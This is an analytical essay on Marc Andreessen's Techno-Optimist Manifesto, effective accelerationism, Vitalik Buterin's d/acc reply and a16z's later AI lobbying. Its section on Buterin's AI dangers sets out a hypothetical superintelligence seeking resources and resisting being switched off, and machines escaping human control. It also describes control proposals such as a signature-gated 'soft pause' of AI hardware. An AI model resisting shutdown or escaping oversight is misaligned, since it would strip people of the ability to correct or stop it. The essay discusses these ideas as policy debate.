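# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

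## October 2023: what the manifesto argues and where its ideas come from

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is an essay of about 5,200 words by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He posted it on 16 October 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm he founded with Ben Horowitz. Andreessen argues that technology, developed as fast as free markets can develop it, produces nearly everything good in human life, and that the ideas that slow it down are the enemy. Artificial intelligence is central to the argument.

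Andreessen made his name as a programmer at the University of Illinois, where he co-created the web browser Mosaic. It became the foundation of Netscape, the defining company of the early internet according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. He and Horowitz started their firm, usually called a16z, in 2009. It invests in software, cryptocurrency and AI companies, and it put $400 million into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. A disclaimer under the manifesto attributes such posts to their authors and not to the firm, but the firm's investments are still relevant because it owns stakes in the kind of company that gains from lighter regulation.

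In June 2023 a16z published the manifesto's direct forerunner, Andreessen's 7,000-word essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. ChatGPT had been out for half a year, and several heads of AI laboratories had just signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington.

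The June essay addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, poison public life with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen dismisses the first four. He calls the idea that AI will kill humanity a "category error" because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and because it never evolved to fight for survival and so wants nothing. He accepts the fifth fear and proposes to address it with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He thinks the greatest danger is that China wins the AI race. He divides the people who warn about AI into "Baptists", who believe what they preach, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, a pairing taken from the history of Prohibition. He counts paid AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers. He also writes that "AI risk" has become a cult.

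Four months later, Andreessen dropped the personal attacks and widened his argument from AI to technology as a whole. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) read the manifesto as a sequel that carries the first essay's themes "to new extremes".

### From growth to 50 billion people

The manifesto opens with a list of what Andreessen calls lies: that technology takes jobs, lowers wages, ruins the environment, corrupts children. His reply starts from growth. Everything good is "downstream of growth", he writes, and a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it has. Growth has three possible sources, namely more people, more natural resources and better technology. Developed countries are losing population, and resources run into physical and political limits, so technology is the only source that can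 last for ever. (He adds that the world's population may already be shrinking. It was still rising.)

Most economists would accept much of this. The textbook account also holds that output per person depends in the long run on productivity. Andreessen goes much further when he writes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. His evidence is a list of successes: the Green Revolution against starvation, electric light against darkness, and vaccines against pandemics. These examples cannot establish a claim about every problem, and he includes no case where the remedy failed or came too late.

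Andreessen argues that markets steer the whole process, and he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Economic facts, such as what a particular buyer wants or a particular seller can supply, are scattered among millions of people, and no central office can collect them. Prices convey that information. Entrepreneurs can see from a high price where people want more of something, and competition among them then brings the price down. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) remarks that Hayek might seem a surprising inspiration for a technological creed, since he fiercely attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", the doctrine of the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon. Farrell also counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto.

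Andreessen calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. He describes a loop in which new technology lowers prices, leaving people with money to spend. Their spending creates demand for new goods and services, and entrepreneurs hire people and build machines to supply them. He argues that the loop never ends because human wants are endless, and he defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep the loop speeding up.

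The machine runs on intelligence and energy, and each is supposed to increase the supply of the other. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply the total by a thousand, using nuclear fission now and fusion later. Once both inputs are "too cheap to meter", a phrase the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission used in 1954 to describe future electricity, all physical goods should become as cheap as pencils. Abundance on this scale could support a far larger population, with 50 billion people on Earth and more to follow on other planets. The 50 billion figure drew the most notice, and Jones (2023) singled it out.

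Andreessen presents AI as the newest and strongest source of intelligence, calling it a "universal problem solver" and predicting an "intelligence takeoff". He writes that AI can prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that slowing it down would therefore cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He expects AI to raise wages, "with no upper bound", by making workers more productive. He also expects comparative advantage (the principle that trade benefits even a party that does everything better) to keep employment high.

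### What Nordhaus measured

According to the manifesto, the economist William Nordhaus has shown that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, and the other 98% flows to society. Andreessen uses this figure to make a moral argument, concluding that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

The figure comes from Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Suppose that everyone in an industry can make a product at cost C₀ and that competition holds the price there. An inventor finds a way to make it at the lower cost C₁. Nordhaus assumes that the inventor then charges

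P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁),

where α is the share of the saving that the inventor keeps. If α is zero, customers get the whole benefit, and if α is one, the inventor does. The inventor's share then shrinks every year as patents lapse and rivals copy the idea or improve on it. To estimate α, Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth across the whole US business sector outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He arrived at about 7% in the first year. For the rate of shrinkage he assumed 20% a year, a figure consistent with data on how often owners renew their patents. On those numbers an inventor who keeps seven cents of each dollar saved at the start keeps less than one cent ten years later. Adding up all the years, with assumptions about growth and interest, gave 2.2%. His various estimates ran from 1.3% to 3.3%.

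Andreessen reports the headline result fairly, but what he builds on it is weaker. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal, risk-adjusted return on investment, so the 2% leaves out the ordinary returns that investors in research also keep. The figure is also an average over half a century and nearly a whole economy, and the share differs a great deal between industries. Drug makers with strong patents may keep a large part of the gains, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the research bureau that issued the paper. Finally, the social benefit in the ratio is a gain in measured productivity, with no deduction for pollution or the losses of people whose trade disappeared.

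The word "philanthropic" does not fit Nordhaus's model, in which inventors give nothing away. They charge the price that earns them most and lose the remaining profit to competitors. As Nordhaus puts it, American capitalism "grinds Schumpeterian profits into such a fine powder" that they barely show in the national statistics. This supports the broad claim that customers have received most of the benefit of new technology. It does not make the process inherently generous, because the customers' share depends on how easily rivals can enter and copy, and a firm protected from them would keep more. Nordhaus used the result to explain why stock-market investors of the late 1990s had probably paid too much for technology companies.

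### A constrained vision without limits

Andreessen denies being a utopian and says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "Constrained Vision". Sowell uses the term for people who see human nature as fixed and flawed and expect every policy to involve a trade-off. People with an unconstrained vision think that those who know better can remake human beings and their institutions. Yet Andreessen also wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

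Andreessen could defend himself by pointing out that Sowell's constraint is on human nature and doesn't rule out unlimited electricity. His account of markets does take people as they are: it relies on self-interest, and he jokes that anyone who has met people will be glad of that. But other passages are hard to reconcile with Sowell's constraint, such as the one about "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves", which comes under a heading about becoming supermen. A follower of Sowell would also ask what people lose with each new technology and who loses it, and Andreessen says almost nothing about this. He clearly admits only that machines take some choices away from people, and he immediately adds that the gain is larger than the loss.

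The manifesto has other apparent inconsistencies. Andreessen rules out population as a lasting source of growth, but later presents a vast population as a reward of growth and says that more people will produce more ideas. He commends testing ideas empirically, but supplies a reading list "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" shortly before naming socialism and statism as enemies. Meyer found that description as implausible as the manifesto's denial of utopia. These problems do not refute the economics, but they suggest that the text works better as a call to arms, which is what a manifesto usually is, than as a reasoned argument.

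### The enemy

"The Enemy" is the most quoted section of the essay, and people often describe it loosely. Andreessen begins by saying who the enemies are: "not bad people", he writes, "but rather bad ideas". He then alleges a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades under twelve names: existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), sustainability, ESG (the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies), the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the Precautionary Principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth and the limits of growth.

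A second list follows, in which most sentences begin "Our enemy is". The enemies include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, speech control, the ivory tower and Nietzsche's "Last Man", a comfortable creature who has stopped wanting anything. They also include corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels, which many of Andreessen's critics oppose too. Andreessen is harshest on the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a possibly harmful technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe enough. He calls it "deeply immoral" and says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. Histories more often trace the principle to West German clean-air policy in the 1970s.

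Andreessen names no AI safety researchers or organisations. He lists "deceleration" among the enemies but never uses "decel", the online insult for people who want to slow technology down. He also leaves out the June essay's attacks on safety researchers' motives. Still, he doesn't always keep his criticism of ideas separate from criticism of people. He says "our elites" want "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death", and describes people "captured" by the bad ideas as sick with resentment. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he said he had aimed the piece at elite culture because the general public was largely happy with technology.

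The twelve names also cover things that have little in common. De-growth is a programme for shrinking economic activity. Trust and safety departments remove fraud and child abuse material from websites, and banks practise risk management so they can keep lending. Someone who opposes de-growth has no particular reason to oppose the other two, and Andreessen gives none beyond asserting that many of these ideas derive from communism.

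### The patron saints

In place of references, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints". About a third are economists, most of them defenders of free markets, such as Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. Others are historians and popular writers who describe the modern age as a story of progress, including Joel Mokyr, Deirdre McCloskey, Matt Ridley and Marian Tupy. The list also includes futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, Buckminster Fuller and Kevin Kelly, scientists and engineers from Ada Lovelace to Richard Feynman, and a fictional character, John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

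Some of the manifesto's "patron saints" have held views that fit poorly with it. Bertrand Russell spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons. William Nordhaus, who won his Nobel Prize for work on the economics of climate change, has long argued for a carbon tax. That position is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, which lists sustainability among its enemies.

The remaining names make the text unusual: Friedrich Nietzsche, the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, Nick Land, and two pseudonymous accounts from the online movement of effective accelerationism. One of those accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, heads the list, as Farrell pointed out in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for The Economist. The list is alphabetical by first name and the "@" sign sorts ahead of the letters, so it is easy to read too much into its position.

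The manifesto's closest borrowing is from Marinetti. Midway through, Andreessen says he will "paraphrase a manifesto of a different time and place" and gives three sentences in quotation marks, which begin "Beauty exists only in struggle" and end with the demand that technology be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The source is the seventh article of Marinetti's *The Futurist Manifesto* of 1909. Andreessen's wording matches one English version exactly, except that he replaces "Poetry" with "Technology". A different translation, *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, words the whole article differently, so he evidently copied from a particular text. He does not name Marinetti there but includes him among the saints listed at the end.

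Two articles further on, Marinetti glorifies war as "the only cure for the world", along with militarism and "contempt for woman". The next article calls for the demolition of museums and libraries. Ten years later he co-wrote the founding manifesto of Italian Fascism. Andreessen borrows none of that, and he lists authoritarianism among his enemies and liberal democracy among the things worth defending. He does share the Futurists' love of risk and machines, their scorn for professors, and their belief that struggle is good in itself. Changing "poetry" to "technology" also alters the sense of the quotation. A violent poem hurts nobody, but a violent technology might, so one would want to know what the violence consists of. A reader who does not recognise the quotation would not know to ask.

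Andreessen takes the term "techno-capital" from the British philosopher Nick Land but reverses its meaning. Land was a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of writers on technology and capitalism in the 1990s. He treats capitalism as a force that sets its own direction, without people steering it, and dissolves any social order in its way. In his writing from that decade, techno-capital escapes its makers' control and humanity does not survive in any recognisable form. Land does not present this as a warning. Andreessen keeps the idea of a powerful machine but puts people in charge of it, writing that "It serves us" and that all the machines "work for us".

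The manifesto contains no argument for this reversal. Andreessen comes closest to one in the June essay, where he holds that AI cannot escape human control because it is not alive and has no aims. But Land's machine could escape control without being alive if competition were strong enough that anyone who tried to slow down would lose to someone who did not, and Andreessen counts such competition among the machine's virtues. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, later criticized the same weakness.

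### Effective accelerationism

The movement behind the pseudonymous accounts, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began with a May 2022 newsletter by four people using their Twitter names, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause human extinction. The e/acc founders thought this risk negligible, and argued that if it did exist, many competing AI systems in an open market would contain it better than a government could.

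The founders of e/acc base their philosophical case on physics. Jeremy England, a physicist, has proposed that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of that energy, and that life may have begun in this way. They extend this idea to civilisation. They argue that living things disperse energy better than rocks, and that an industrial society with advanced AI would do it better still. Growth therefore follows what they call the will of the universe, and humanity ought to use as much energy as it can and spread through space. They measure success by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy consumption.

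The argument is weakest where it moves from what tends to happen to what ought to happen. If England is right, the theory explains something about how life arises, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to disperse energy. A process can disperse energy very well and still do harm, as a forest fire does.

Andreessen shares the movement's conclusions. He wants fast AI development, enormous growth in energy and little regulation, and he had put "e/acc" in his own social media profile. But the manifesto leaves out the movement's physics, including entropy and the Kardashev scale, and never uses the term "effective accelerationism". More importantly, some e/acc writing accepts that AI might one day replace humans as the dominant species and treats this as evolution taking its course, whereas Andreessen calls people "the ultimate resource" and wants many more of them. His version is easier to defend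 in public, but it also depends more on the assurance that machines will keep working for us.

In December 2023 Forbes identified @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. That month the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned against the movement's outlook in a speech, a sign of how widely it had become known beyond its newsletter. After Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, technology executives took up the movement's themes under their own names. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, explicitly invoked effective accelerationism, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box welcomed an end to "over-regulation". By 2026 lobbyists and political committees, including a16z's, were working to resist AI rules, and the pseudonymous accounts mattered less. The firm had not abandoned the manifesto, however, and on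 1 January 2026 it reissued the podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) had answered listeners' questions about it.

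## October 2023 to 2025: the critics and Buterin's d/acc

Technology executives quickly praised the manifesto, including Tobias Lütke, co-founder of the online shopping company Shopify; Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; and the investor Steven Sinofsky. Andreessen sat on Coinbase's board, and Sinofsky was a board partner at Andreessen's firm, a16z. Writers outside the industry were divided, and some of the most useful replies came from self-described techno-optimists who rejected part of the argument.

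The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84% of them. He thought the rest were exaggerated, and he rejected acceleration where AI carries an existential risk. The percentage overstates his agreement with Andreessen because it gives every statement the same weight. A reader can accept ninety statements about electric light, vaccines and prices and still reject the policy they are meant to support.

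The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto as a remedy for the pessimism of the 2010s, and the economists Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans also wrote broadly favourable replies. Smith's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* restates the idea, separating the prediction that technology will advance from the judgment that this will do good. Andreessen conflates the two. Many AI safety researchers expect very fast progress and dread it, so evidence that AI is improving quickly cannot settle the argument with them.

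### Motives, creed and side effects

Critics' first complaint was that Andreessen was serving his own interests. In a Washington Post column, Adam Lashinsky called the manifesto a "self-serving cry for help", and the historian Adam Tooze read it as the outlook of a small elite of venture capitalists. Self-interest does not make Andreessen's argument false, although he denied that same defence to the safety researchers he called "Bootleggers". His self-interest is still a good reason to check how he chose his evidence.

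Tooze also saw a Christian confession of faith in the repeated "We believe", and Farrell called the text a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress". The journalist Elizabeth Spiers found it "rambling and often contradictory". A defender can reply that the rise in living standards is well documented. Tooze's criticism applies better to the manifesto's forecast, since past progress does not guarantee that the next technology will behave like earlier ones.

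Ezra Klein of The New York Times called the manifesto's political outlook "reactionary futurism" and argued that its contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. Andreessen believes that the public largely likes technology, but this is doubtful for AI, since more than 70% of Americans in a November 2023 Ipsos survey favoured standards to test whether it is safe.

Andreessen writes that markets create the wealth that pays for welfare, and he sees no conflict between the two. *Yes, I am a techno-optimist* shares his enthusiasm but argues that capitalism paid for welfare only because governments taxed and redistributed the wealth. Andreessen's best answer is that customers have received most of the value of new technology, as Nordhaus's estimate suggests, and that people in poor countries live much longer than they did a century ago. But this does not settle the argument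 about tax, because governments taxed and spent throughout that century.

The physicist Mark Buchanan, another self-described techno-optimist, accused Andreessen of ignoring technology's side effects. Andreessen's answer to such problems is more technology. Buchanan pointed to researchers working on safer plastics and better recycling, whose goal is sustainability, which Andreessen lists among his enemies.

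In June 2023, before the manifesto appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, a rebuttal to Andreessen's earlier essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Some accounts still count him among the manifesto's critics. He disputed the claim that AI has no aims of its own, an objection that also bears on the manifesto's assurance that machines work for us.

### Buterin on speed and direction

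Vitalik Buterin wrote the fullest reply, *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word essay. He posted it on 27 November, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He had shown drafts to people on both sides of the argument, including Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at a16z, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone.

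Buterin begins from a position close to Andreessen's. He notes that world life expectancy rose so much over the past century that the two world wars appear only as dips on a chart of it. He thinks American regulators are too slow to approve drugs, and he is "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing technology, since even a decade's delay would do great harm. But he holds that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. Some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others, and he does not expect people seeking profit to single them out.

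Buterin agrees that one generation of technology often repairs the damage done by the last, but he credits this to coordinated effort, "not an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". His evidence is the history of pollution. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. London's air is far cleaner than it was during the Great Smog of 1952, and Buterin saw the air in Chinese cities improve between 2014 and 2020. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

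Andreessen could correctly reply that chemical companies invented the replacement refrigerants and that competing factories brought down the price of solar panels. But manufacturers had little reason to switch refrigerants until governments restricted the old ones, and for years subsidies created much of the demand for solar power.

### Two dangers from AI

Buterin thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it may become a stronger kind of mind than ours. He relies on the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and protection from interference, so a superintelligent system might seek both. This could bring it into conflict with humans, who occupy those resources and could switch it off. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI will kill everyone. He calls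 the danger speculative, but thinks the case for it has survived enough scrutiny to deserve some worry.

Buterin wants humans to do more than survive alongside superintelligent AI. When people recommended an appealing vision of that future to him, they most often chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably while machines make every important decision. He compares these humans to pets. He also doubts that people could stay in command, as they do in *Star Trek*, because a civilisation that left decisions to faster machines would outcompete one that insisted on human control, an argument the manifesto does not answer.

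The other danger comes from people who control AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders, and have never been able to watch everyone at once. AI could remove both limits. Buterin observes that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that a political elite of 500 could use similar tools to control a country permanently. He therefore distrusts plans to make AI safe by giving one body control of it, including a proposed "multinational AGI consortium" that would build the most advanced systems.

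He ran nine informal polls across three platforms to find out whether others shared this distrust. He asked people whether they would rather have one group control advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. On each platform, he ran separate polls for a corporation, a government and a multinational body. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

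Buterin admits that each poll was small, and he relies on how uniform the results were. But people who follow a cryptocurrency developer probably distrust central control more than most people do, whatever platform they use, so the agreement among the polls is weaker evidence than it seems. The polls also left out the option Andreessen wants, which is many companies competing without delay.

Buterin considers that option separately and thinks it is unstable. Ethereum's developers wanted no single program to run most of their network, and it took deliberate effort to bring the share of the leading one, Prysm, down from above 70% to under 45%. If AI systems could improve themselves, the leader might pull away too fast for anyone to restore the balance.

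### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, as long as they do not give more power to a central authority.

The first half of this is an older idea, differential technology development, which human.tech's *What is d/acc* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is that even if nobody can permanently stop a dangerous technology, people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Effective air filters and fast vaccine production would do much more good if they came before cheap tools for designing viruses. Researchers at Oxford set out the principle in detail in 2022, and effective altruists had adopted it before Buterin did.

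Buterin also argues politically that where attack is easy, people need a powerful protector who can become their ruler, while easy defence lets small communities govern themselves. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a system in which the cantons hold much of the power, and he contrasts it with the open steppes of Eurasia. He hopes good defensive technology could give everyone the kind of protection that mountains gave the Swiss.

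He divides defence into four fields:

- **Physical infrastructure.** Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, so he favours tools that let people live without distant suppliers. Starlink's satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected during the war, is a working example.
- **Biology.** Filtering and monitoring indoor air would slow any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified yet.
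- **Cyber defence.** This covers attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, the holder of a digital passport can prove citizenship of a country without revealing which citizen they are.
- **Information defence.** Here people disagree about who is misleading whom. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter, displays the notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, so one side cannot win by numbers alone.

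Buterin acknowledges that none of this settles what to do about superintelligence. He proposes that humans merge with it in stages. Developers would first build tools that work with a person step by step, such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would then shorten the exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and people might eventually run their minds on computers. Keeping a human in each decision should make it less likely that the AI pursues something nobody wanted.

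The proposal to merge humans with machines is the least convincing part of Buterin's essay, because his own reasoning counts against it. If competition favours civilisations that leave decisions to machines, it should also favour machines without a slow human component over machines that have one. A merger would need protection from that competition, and he does not say what would provide it.

### Objections to d/acc

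Readers with little else in common liked Buterin's essay. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how it combined ideas that people usually set against each other. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, a newsletter from a group that warns about extinction, found it more nuanced than the accelerationists' position. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, preferred it to both accelerationism and effective altruism, which it described as branches of one Silicon Valley ideology that ends in authoritarianism. d/acc forbids very little, so it was easier to offer to everyone. Buterin told accelerationists that it was a more selective kind of e/acc, and told effective altruists that it was a new name for something they already believed.

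One difficulty is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. Laboratories study dangerous viruses to make vaccines, and a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first. Buterin concedes that some cases are unclear, but says the same is true of "freedom" and "equality", which are still useful ideas. His reply is fair, but it does not address the harder problem that the balance between attack and defence can change after people have come to depend on a defence. Cryptography is central to his plans for the internet, yet in October 2026 he warned that advances in AI could weaken it, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*.

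Commenters on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debating AI risk, disputed the lesson Buterin drew from pollution. Smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer did their damage over years, which gave people time to notice and respond, but people might not get a second chance with a superintelligent AI. The objection weakens the manifesto's case more than Buterin's, because he treats AI as an exception for much the same reason and wants defences in place beforehand. Still, it shows that his examples cannot support confidence about AI. They also leave open whether air filters and secure software would work against an opponent much cleverer than their designers.

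### Liability and a pause

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety advocates. They told him that if human-level AI were three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow dangerous ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) accepted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point, and set out what he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

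Buterin remained wary of detailed rules. A Californian bill had covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below that threshold. Governments would also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

Buterin therefore starts with legal liability. If users had to pay for the harm their AI did, they would want tools that follow instructions closely, and developers would have a reason to supply them. Many users could not pay for a disaster, so he would extend liability to the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would give everyone with a vulnerable laboratory or data centre a reason to secure it. Liability suits harms that leave someone able to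 sue and someone able to pay. It does nothing about extinction, which would leave neither, and he acknowledges that it does little about armies.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would prepare a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that needed three digital signatures every week to keep running, each from a different major international body, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

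A cut of that size would leave between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power. Buterin thinks this could decide whether humans win a fast struggle with a runaway AI. He calls both proposals stopgaps, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today. The pause is also in tension with his distrust of central power. If the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could halt most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. He can reply that a power to stop everyone equally is safer than a power to build alone. But governments would have to agree to the pause before the crisis, and manufacturers would have to install the chips.

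### Funding and the argument in 2026

Defences that protect everybody are hard to sell, because people who do not pay benefit too. Buterin paid for some of the early work through Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021 and supports open-source projects against airborne disease. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, set up the def/acc programme, which 80,000 Hours advertised with its interview of Buterin. Owocki (2026) wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc still had "a funding problem" and needed people to identify and vet the projects that actually reduce harm. The shortage supports Buterin's claim that profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. Nordhaus's figure also supports this claim, because an inventor who keeps only 2% of the benefit has little reason to invest in something whose value is mostly to other people.

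In April 2026 Andreessen's firm posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Buterin and e/acc's Guillaume Verdon. They discussed thermodynamics, open-source hardware and whether anyone should slow AI down. Coinlive reported, apparently from the same debate, that Buterin thinks it would be safer for human-level AI to arrive in eight years than in four.

By the end of the year Buterin was also arguing with people who share his fear of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended what he called "plan C", in which the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause together just before their systems become dangerous, use their lead to make those systems safe, and release the result just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) answered that this amounts to the same thing as open nationalism about AI, because in both cases people who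 trust themselves accelerate to beat people they do not trust.

A serious argument for Plan C is that if careful companies stop, careless ones will lead. Buterin replied, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), that several groups could adopt the plan at once and race each other, each treating the others as the threat. He preferred to spread defensive AI widely, and suggested dividing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) among several jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. He also sympathised with laboratories that publish their weights for anyone to download. Publishing weights would weaken any monopoly, but it would give attackers the same models as defenders, and nobody can recall a model once it is public.

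## 2024 to 2026: from manifesto to lobbying and elections

In December 2023, two months after Andreessen called techno-optimism "not a political philosophy", Horowitz announced on the firm's website that a16z would start giving money to politicians. Regardless of party, it would back candidates who wanted a future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to choke off important technologies. The firm and its founders have since spent heavily on that basis. The manifesto itself probably had little influence on what followed, because many other companies wanted the same policies for ordinary commercial reasons.

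### Little Tech and the Trump endorsement

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. They argued that America leads the world through its technology, economy and armed forces, which reinforce one another, and that start-ups are at the forefront of its technology. They also argued that established companies lobby for rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow, which leads to monopoly and stagnation. They promised to judge politicians on this issue alone, supporting those who supported Little Tech, opposing those who opposed it and working with the undecided.

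The agenda is narrower than the manifesto and in places more moderate. It values technology and markets for keeping one country ahead, while the manifesto values them for enriching all of humanity. The founders also credit universities, government laboratories and long-term public spending on research, which play little part in the manifesto. Their complaint about regulatory capture does not depend on the manifesto's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder.

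Later that month the two men endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile article by the technology writer Mike Masnick, quotes the recording at length. They had dined with Trump for three hours at his golf club in New Jersey, while President Biden had never met them. They read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and said Trump had confirmed it. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China to it. Horowitz thought governments should regulate problems once they appear, and compared earlier action to banning cars in case somebody builds one that does 500 miles an hour. The manifesto makes the same case against the Precautionary Principle, but Andreessen does not share Trump's view that AI is very scary.

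Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of the platform after the dinner. But the AI pledge predates the dinner, since Trump told a crowd in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's executive order on AI. In October 2024, Horowitz said he would donate to Kamala Harris as well because they were friends.

### California's bill and the move into government

The firm's first large fight over an AI law was in California. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. Partners at a16z campaigned against the bill, arguing that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from publishing open models and would hurt start-ups. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September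 2024.

Newsom's veto gave a16z what it wanted, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and the senior Californian Democrat Nancy Pelosi had also opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size, regardless of how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety practices. He would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even without Andreessen's manifesto, and perhaps even without a16z's opposition.

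After the election, people from a16z moved into government. Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida club, helping with the transition. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, the a16z partner who had seen Buterin's drafts, as a senior White House adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, an a16z managing partner, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. In March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), Andreessen joined the president's science and technology council, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The council only gives advice. Its co-chair, David Sacks, had more say over AI policy than any of them, but he came from a different investment firm.

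### What a16z asked of Washington

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. According to the law firm Linklaters, the order had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that told agencies to remove obstacles to AI and draw up an action plan, and a16z had then got everything it had asked for on this point.

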